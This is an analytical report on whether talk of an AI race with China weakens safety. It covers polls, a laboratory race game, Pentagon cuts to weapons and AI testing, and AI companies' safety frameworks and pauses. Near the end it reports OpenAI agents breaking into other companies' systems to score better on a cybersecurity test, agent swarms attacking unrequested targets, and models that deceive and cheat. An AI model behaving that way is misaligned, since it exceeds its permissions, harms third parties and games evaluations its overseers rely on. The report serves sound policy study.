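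Brief searches found no later experiment comparing race wording with neutral wording, though one may exist. Darrell West's 2018 survey for the Brookings Institution found that support for AI in warfare rises if adversaries are developing it. This is closer to the question, but people may be responding to the information about adversaries as well as to the framing. A seven-country experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), randomly varied the features of proposed rules to see which ones people prefer, so it doesn't test race framing.

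### A race in the laboratory

Laboratory games let researchers observe what people do when safety slows them down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online players, who each played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, or the two split it if they tied. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share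 of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players facing a 90 per cent maximum would choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60 per cent, but they found no difference. (They added the 10 per cent group later.) Players' general appetite for risk, as measured by a separate gambling task, also did not predict their choices.

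The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and earns 110.4. Even if the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is still about 99. In all three groups, then, playing Unsafe once against such a rival has a higher expected payoff than always playing Safe.

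After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to each other. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival. The researchers caution that these associations do not prove that one move caused the next.

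The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of race framing. All the players were in a race and had the same kind of instructions, so there was no comparison group without a race or with the race called something else. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident can hurt people who had no say in the decision.

Still, the response to a rival's Unsafe moves is relevant to race talk. Players could see exactly what their rivals had done, but AI companies and governments usually cannot see how much testing their rivals do, so they may rely on what others tell them. A leader who hears in a speech that China is ignoring safety, and believes it, might react as players did to a rival's Unsafe move, but nobody has tested this.

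### Leadership or rules?

Two large surveys have asked Americans how much they care about leading the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey in which 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI development and use from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or higher. Answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. People who knew more about AI put a higher value on American leadership but were no more worried about China, which RAND takes as a sign that the worry is about China in general.

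Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) is based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54 per cent against 34), and the gap was wider between people aged 65 and over and those under 30 (56 per cent against 26). The 2025 survey used a different answer scale, so the two surveys cannot show whether enthusiasm fell between 2025 and 2026.

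Pew also asked which country was ahead in AI. Only 12 per cent said the United States and 36 per cent said China, although the strongest American models lead China's by some months. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader that underestimates its lead gives up safety unnecessarily. Voters do not set safety levels, but politicians who also believe China is ahead would find it easier to justify rushing.

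RAND called its results "a resounding yes" to the idea that Americans see AI as a contest the country must win. But respondents could call leadership critical without weighing it against anything else, because the questions didn't ask what they would give up for it.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, including when the question mentioned China. In March 2025, the firm had asked 2,299 voters a milder version of the question, in which stricter rules might make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority preferred the rules then too. The two results suggest that mentioning China does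 not eliminate support for regulation, but they cannot show how much it reduces that support, because the questions differed in other ways and were asked a year apart.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, also from June 2026, found the largest majorities. Asked to choose between mandatory safety and security standards and no regulation, 78 per cent chose the standards and 8 per cent no regulation. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 per cent. They preferred even a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, by 63 to 17 per cent.

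These figures probably overstate how much support rules would get against the race argument. The option for standards included preventing bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the option for no regulation made users responsible for illegal activity. As the institute describes the choices, neither included the claim that rules might give China the lead. Support in the same survey also depended on the alternative offered. When voters chose between banning local data centres and allowing them without AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. When the alternative included safety rules, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent. An arms-race argument that makes people think the only choices are no rules or defeat could shift opinion in the same way.

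Other polls also found support for AI safeguards, though some come from groups with a stake in the answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a poll in which safeguards for AI were more popular than the view that America should lead China in technology. The poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members fear losing work to AI. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans, which TIME covered, 63 per cent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries such as China. The institute said that respondents also overwhelmingly wanted AI development to continue with safeguards, which suggests that people can want to keep American technology from China and still want rules at home.

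### Why people want both

Part of the apparent contradiction could arise because different people hold the two views. In Pew's survey, 57 per cent did not call American leadership extremely or very important, and they could form a majority for stricter rules on their own. But in Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported keeping America's lead and slowing China down, and a majority of the same sample chose stricter rules over competitiveness. Those majorities must overlap, so some voters held both views.

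One reason may be that people do not see safety and leadership as opposites. Zhang and Dafoe's participants did not treat military investment and cooperation with China as opposites either. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one opposed the other. The correlation was still very weak, at −0.12, among people who had read the war-risks message. Voters may also want America to lead because they expect American AI to be safer, and a lead gained by skipping tests would defeat that purpose.

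The answer also depends on what people think they would lose. A politician who says that rules will make America lose the race may imagine Chinese domination, while a voter may imagine that the best chatbot will be Chinese and accept that if it means fewer accidents. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that voter's enmity is low. This is a guess, because the polls do not measure enmity directly, but it would explain why legislators worry more about "falling behind" than voters do.

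### Military AI in nine countries

The best international evidence on military AI comes from a preregistered survey reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

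That autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to support military uses. People with hawkish views on the use of force were also more likely to support them, but to a lesser extent. Moral opposition to letting machines kill hardly affected support for military AI in general, though it reduced support for the autonomous system.

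People who saw AI as dangerous were slightly more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected them to oppose it. The security dilemma could explain this. If AI is powerful and other countries are building it, going without it looks risky. But people who call AI risky may simply think that it matters, and a survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

This result seems to conflict with Zhang and Dafoe's, in which a warning about danger reduced support for military AI. But the dangers were different. The war-risks message was about losing control in an arms race, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about unemployment, political manipulation, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity. Talking about how dangerous AI is in the hope of slowing the race might have the opposite effect.

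The survey also offers some evidence against the idea that fear of China drives support for military AI. Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive. With a war nearby, that looks more like a response to a real threat than to talk of a technology race.

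Support for military AI was relatively high in China and Taiwan, but there is much less evidence on what Chinese people think about the race itself. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. In the nine-country survey, such optimism was the best predictor of support for military AI. But the students were not asked, as American voters were, to compare winning with safety.

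### Playing the race

Simulation games put people in the position of leaders instead of voters. The best known is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that they have tried to make it much shorter, but "it just doesn't work".

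*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In the games, races between teams tended to destabilise the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Companies and governments also had trouble aligning their interests, which fits the argument that the commercial race is distinct from the national one.

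These patterns are useful for thinking through what could go wrong, and a game can reveal a problem that a simple model leaves out, but they are weak evidence about real leaders. The designers decide what the teams can do and how dangerous AI becomes, so a game partly reflects its designers' theory of the race. The account of which patterns recurred comes from the facilitators, and every game starts with a race, so there is no comparison group without one. Players may also behave recklessly because it makes the game more interesting, and their mistakes have no real consequences.

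A better test would be to run the same game many times with identical rules, randomly assigning some groups to hear it described as a race and others as a shared safety problem. If the groups told it was a race skipped more tests, the description would be the only plausible cause. The experiment would be even more informative if the players were officials or executives, but they are hard to recruit, especially in the numbers needed for a reliable result.

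### From voters to decision-makers

American voters have heard about a race with China for years, and most still want stricter rules on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, only 16 per cent of voters wanted to bar states from regulating it. Race talk may have reduced support for rules, but it has not created a popular majority for deregulation. If it has weakened regulation, it has probably done so without persuading the public that rules are a mistake.

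Officials and executives can act without such a majority, and they have different information and different reasons to hurry than voters do. A defence official may have seen classified estimates of Chinese capabilities. An executive may lose investors if a competitor releases a better model first. A legislator may hear about China mainly from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. Any of them could be more susceptible to race talk than the average voter, or less susceptible because they know how often people use it to sell something.

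Determining which it is requires evidence of which tests these people shortened or cancelled, what reasons they gave at the time, and whether money or an ongoing war would have led them to do the same. Polls and games with members of the public cannot provide that evidence.

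## Has the race argument weakened military testing of AI?

The American military provides the best public record of officials acting on the race argument. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race four times and an "arms race" once, and he counted testing among the things that slow it down. Later that year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that two offices responsible for catching faulty weapons and unsafe AI were badly short of staff. Much of the damage was done before the memorandum.

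### From a race to a set of orders

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "therefore speed wins". Most of his orders follow from this, including one telling the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the AI office) to report every month on "deployment velocity" in seven flagship projects. These range from AI agents for managing battles to chatbots for the department's three million staff. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. A system that failed badly might do poorly on the second measure, but none of the memorandum's metrics directly counts errors or unfinished tests.

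When speed matters, using last year's model is also a disadvantage. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Software needs approval before it can run on a military network, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) puts the usual wait at three to six months or longer. To meet the deadline, the services would have to approve a model in at most a third of that time. The developer normally tests a model before releasing it, but not necessarily for military uses.

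The 30 days run from the day a company releases a model, regardless of what an adversary is doing, so in practice competition between companies sets the military's deadline. Hegseth did not mention China in the memorandum, and he wrote that commercial innovation in America was driving the race.

The race argument turns anything that takes time, including testing, into an obstacle. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and limits on sharing data, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, by Lopez, reports that in a speech at SpaceX the same month he again named testing as a barrier and added, "we are blowing up these barriers".

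In the memorandum, Hegseth told officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how far a system does what people intend. He gave no evidence for this claim, and the existence of a race does not prove it, since an army can also lose by fielding weapons that fail. The claim also requires believing that delays do more harm than faults, which in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms is the belief of a team with high enmity. Yet Hegseth also wrote that the American military was ahead, and in their model a lead leaves more room for caution.

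### Responsible AI, before and after

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a "responsible AI" strategy with 64 tasks in 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that the department expected trustworthy systems to overcome people's hesitation about using them. According to Courtney, the 2022 strategy called responsible AI a "force multiplier" and rejected a final check before fielding as insufficient. Officials in 2022 therefore saw careful assessment as a way to get AI to soldiers sooner, while Hegseth in 2026 saw testing as a cause of delay.

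Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. Contracts must allow "any lawful use", and the AI office must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. Competition with other countries is only part of the reason for these changes. He also presented the new definition as an end to "equitable AI" and social-justice goals, and that political dispute has little to do with which country is ahead.

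Congress, meanwhile, was asking for more testing. The annual defence act, signed three weeks before the memorandum, required a team to develop performance standards and testing procedures for the department's AI models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive that requirement, because it is law. But many detailed rules exist only in department policy. The board could apparently waive, for example, the rule in the operational testing office's 2024 manual that the government must test AI on data the contractor did not use for training. Without that rule, a model could score well because it had been trained on the test data.

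Waivers also make hasty deployment harder to identify. Once the board waives a test, a unit that fields the system without running it no longer breaks the department's rules, although it may still fall short of accepted practice.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump told security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also ordered standard testing methods within 120 days and an updated directive on autonomous weapons within 90. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that he made no office responsible for assuring that AI is reliable and provided no money for that work. He did assign officials to write the testing methods, but people are also needed to run the tests.

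### Fewer people to test weapons

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions, independently of the services that buy them. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's review *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each area.

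| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The whole office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cuts, according to GAO figures in a letter from lawmakers that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. The table's first column shows fewer, perhaps because it omits units that no longer exist. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished two units, one of which handled emerging technologies. Other press accounts give different starting numbers, such as the 82 civilians in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing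 office in half, appoints new leader*, partly because some count people and others count posts.

The office's oversight list also shrank by 35 per cent, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. But its civilian posts fell by 76 per cent. GAO gives no figure for programmes per person, but dividing programmes by civilian posts gives about 2.1 before the cuts, 5.8 just after them and, if the list stayed at 173, 3.8 in January 2026. The load on the people who assess weapons was heavier than that, because some of these posts are administrative.

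Those staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, and its staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid realistic tests.

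GAO's review covers all kinds of weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. It is relevant because the testing office wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI and now has far fewer people to check that people follow it. Military Times points out that GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with hidden faults, but no case where this had happened. Outsiders would now struggle to find such a case, because the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026.

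### Three people in ten posts

GAO's October report is about AI itself. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks from 2022 were still unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that meetings could have helped to solve problems they had in those months.

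GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system's outputs after deployment. Ten cases cannot represent the department's 378 or more uses of AI. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum, so it provides a baseline for judging the memorandum's effects.

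A change in the chain of command may matter as much as the empty posts. In August 2025 the AI office, which used to report to the deputy secretary, moved under the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth later put the same under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board. This official must also by law oversee whether developmental testing, which is done while engineers are still designing a system, is adequate. Giving the power to waive tests to someone who knows which ones are useless has some merit, but it leaves the smaller operational testing office as one of the few places from which an independent tester can object.

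### What the memorandum did not cause

Hegseth ordered the testing cuts more than seven months before he issued the AI memorandum. He said at the time that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered rapid deployment, and that the changes would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The responsible-AI council stopped meeting even earlier, under the previous administration, and its officials said other work was the reason.

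The dates rule out the memorandum as the cause of the cuts, but not race thinking in general, because Trump had already made American "dominance" in AI official policy in January 2025. Still, none of Hegseth's stated reasons connects the cuts to AI, and there are simpler explanations. The whole department lost about 10 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025, according to *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026). The department also told Senator Warren that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, took part in the review behind the testing cuts. But general shrinkage cannot explain why the testing office lost three-quarters of its civilian posts, so someone must have wanted the office to do less.

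Hegseth evidently wanted less testing for all weapons. In November 2025 he announced an overhaul of how the military buys them, and his memorandum called for less oversight of testing. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. By January, then, he was applying to AI a policy he already had for ships and missiles. The clearest addition for AI was the 30-day rule, which makes sense only for a technology that companies replace every few months.

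### A real war

On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the memorandum, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, the military used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That averages one every minute and a half, although many people were working at once. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

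The software behind this was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017, long before Hegseth's memorandum. CSET notes that an Army corps had shown years earlier that 20 people using it could do targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003. A commander at war has an obvious reason to use such a tool, whatever politicians say about China. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation hours after the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. The command evidently still depended on the model.

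During the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence went up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) infers that the military was choosing targets faster than people could verify them. It also disputes that Claude picks targets, describing it as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together.

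Minab is weak evidence that skipping an AI test leads to deaths. The known error was in old data, which a slower, all-human team might also have trusted. Testing Claude alone would not have exposed the error, but a realistic test of the whole process at wartime speed might have, by showing how many outdated entries reach the final list unnoticed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop. That safeguard works only if those people have time to check the system's output.

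The effects of war and race talk are hard to separate because Hegseth merged the two, telling officials to act in peacetime "as if we were at war". The memorandum came before the war, so the war cannot have caused it. But the war is a simpler explanation for the rapid use of AI since February, and any study that attributes wartime deployments to the memorandum will exaggerate its effect. The most useful evidence would be a list of the requirements that the Barrier Removal Board has waived, with dates and reasons. It would show whether officials dropped AI tests before the fighting began, and whether the reason they gave was the race, the war or that the test was useless.

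### The case for moving faster

Some critics of the new policy agree that the military had been too slow. Kane and Chaudhry call the barriers that the Pentagon removed "long overdue for removal". Adoption was still below 50 per cent even after the Pentagon claimed a 1,775 per cent increase in AI use, according to Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). Weapons buying in general is also slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) reports that the Pentagon expected 79 major programmes to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. A process that slow would deliver an AI model long after it was obsolete, and soldiers would go without whatever protection it offered in the meantime.

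Programme managers often blame testing for delays that, according to GAO, usually come from faults and unrealistic plans that the tests only reveal. GAO recommends involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds, asking users for feedback throughout, and using digital twins, which are computer models of the system. Engineers can then fix a fault in the design instead of in a finished weapon. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter.

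This approach suits generative AI particularly well. Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works when the models keep changing. A permanent team could run each new model through the same set of military tasks, and might meet the 30-day deadline without testing less thoroughly. But this would take more testers, and Hegseth had cut their number. Without such tests, nobody knows how a model tends to fail, and operators who are surprised by a failure may stop using it, in which case the rush would have slowed adoption. Orders to hurry have not reliably sped up the work so far, either. The flagship projects were due to give their first demonstrations by July 2026, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline.

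### How much risk is acceptable?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticised the reasoning behind Hegseth's ranking of risks before he wrote it. Their argument starts from the risk threshold, the level above which someone must act on a risk and below which people may accept it. Engineers can estimate how dangerous a system is, but society must decide how much danger to accept. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks of life. With a limit like that, whether a power station is safe enough doesn't depend on a rival's progress.

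Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have invoked the supposed race with China instead, so that almost any risk seems acceptable if the alternative is to lose. They also accuse these groups of borrowing terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", and using them so loosely that weak checks sound rigorous. In their view, armed forces then adopt unreliable systems that an adversary can exploit, so the race argument weakens the country it was supposed to protect.

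Hegseth's sentence fits this account closely. He compared the risks of slowness and imperfect alignment without saying how large either was, so no test result could show that a system was too dangerous to field. But Khlaaf and Myers West argue from history and concepts, and do not measure whether any military threshold has fallen. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the military's own safety standard, which still defines acceptable risk.

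The history also complicates their case. Starr, who had helped develop the atomic bomb and approved of its use against Japan, worked out his limits during a real arms race, so racing evidently does not have to lower safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West would reply that elected representatives and regulators helped set the Cold War limits, whereas technologists are now setting their own. However, Starr's limit was for power stations, and a commander who expects to lose a battle without a new weapon may reasonably accept more risk than people living beside a reactor.

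### Other militaries

There is far less evidence about testing in other armed forces. Defense One says that the tendency to choose targets faster than people can verify them is even stronger in the Israeli military, but gives no figures. If that is right, war is a more likely cause than the race argument, since Israel has been fighting and is not a contender in the race between the United States and China.

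China has no public counterpart to GAO's audits. In his June memorandum, Trump claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence. Whether or not the claim is true, American officials who believe it may respond by taking more risks themselves, as players in the laboratory race did when a rival made an Unsafe move.

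## Do AI companies release sooner because of the race?

AI companies have two reasons to hurry. Competitors may take their customers, researchers and investors, and politicians tell them that America must beat China. Both pressures encourage early release, so a rushed release alone is not enough to tell which one caused it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentioned both when explaining in an interview why he did not favour stopping AI. He said that geopolitical adversaries would build it anyway, and that trillions of dollars of capital worked against even a slight slowdown.

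Commercial pressure alone could explain a lot of haste. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a few lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money, and notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before its stock-market flotation. A company that believes in a market that large has a reason to hurry even without competition from China.

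### Shorter tests and later reports

The best-known case of shortened testing is OpenAI's. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people checking the company's o3 model for dangerous abilities had less than a week, while one tester had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and the newspaper listed Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies, as the competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster.

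Some safety reports also came out after the products they covered. OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report on 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available that March and published its first safety document in April, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer. The tests themselves may not have been late, since a company can finish testing before it finishes writing the report. But outsiders could not check the results until people were already using the models.

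Whether these releases were hasty depends on what each company's rules required. OpenAI may have satisfied its own rules in a week, and if it did, the complaint is about the rules rather than haste.

### What the safety frameworks allow

The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of risk. Some of these frameworks allow the developer to take rivals' safeguards into account. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risk had actually changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 framework, writing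 that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Any developer with a dangerous enough model could trigger the exception, whether in China or nearby in San Francisco, because neither company specified a country. A Chinese open-weight model is a plausible trigger because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards.

The reasoning behind these exceptions is that a second dangerous model adds little to the risk from the first. This is fairly convincing for misuse, because if one public model already explains how to make a weapon, a second that does the same helps few additional criminals. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because each new model could itself go wrong, however reckless the competitor was.

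OpenAI's exception may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to judge its Astra model. Such exceptions, like the Pentagon's waivers, make hasty deployment harder to identify.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

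Anthropic had gone further than its competitors by committing, in a policy it adopted in 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy committed Anthropic to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

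Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It repeated the point in a later report. According to Fudan University's summary, the company said that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world safer. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted any pause to include the leading laboratories, with a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not believe the call for a pause was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

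Anthropic's argument is sound for a single company, but the result is bad when every company follows it. Each can truthfully say that pausing alone would achieve little, so none pauses, even if all would prefer to pause together. The promise to delay also applies only to a company that thinks it is ahead, so it may bind none of them when several are nearly level.

These reasons are about competitors, most of them American. National rhetoric plays a smaller, indirect part. Anthropic also said that the government had come to favour competitiveness over safety, which left little prospect of a law holding every company to the same standard. If talk of beating China helped prevent that law, it also helped end Anthropic's promise, even if nobody at the company was thinking about China.

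### Companies that slowed down

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes a letter in which employees of several laboratories asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

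OpenAI slowed down again in August, after finding that Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level its framework calls critical. As Constantin describes, it put its largest training run on hold and, for about two weeks, paused the training that prepares models for release. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable models, which takes about 20 per cent extra computing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had to assume that safety slows a developer down, and OpenAI's figure is a rare published measure of the resources it takes. OpenAI had not used this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated that model.

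In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the framework delayed the model but did not stop it. But the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

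These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition always keeps companies from slowing down. But OpenAI slowed down after an embarrassing accident, when rushing could also have hurt its business. Anthropic also slowed temporarily that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

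### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei took up that demand in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow how quickly they make models more capable so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that the Hugging Face breach had shown a swarm of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

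He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones to come. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these behaviors, and he believed one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic promised to allow this whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

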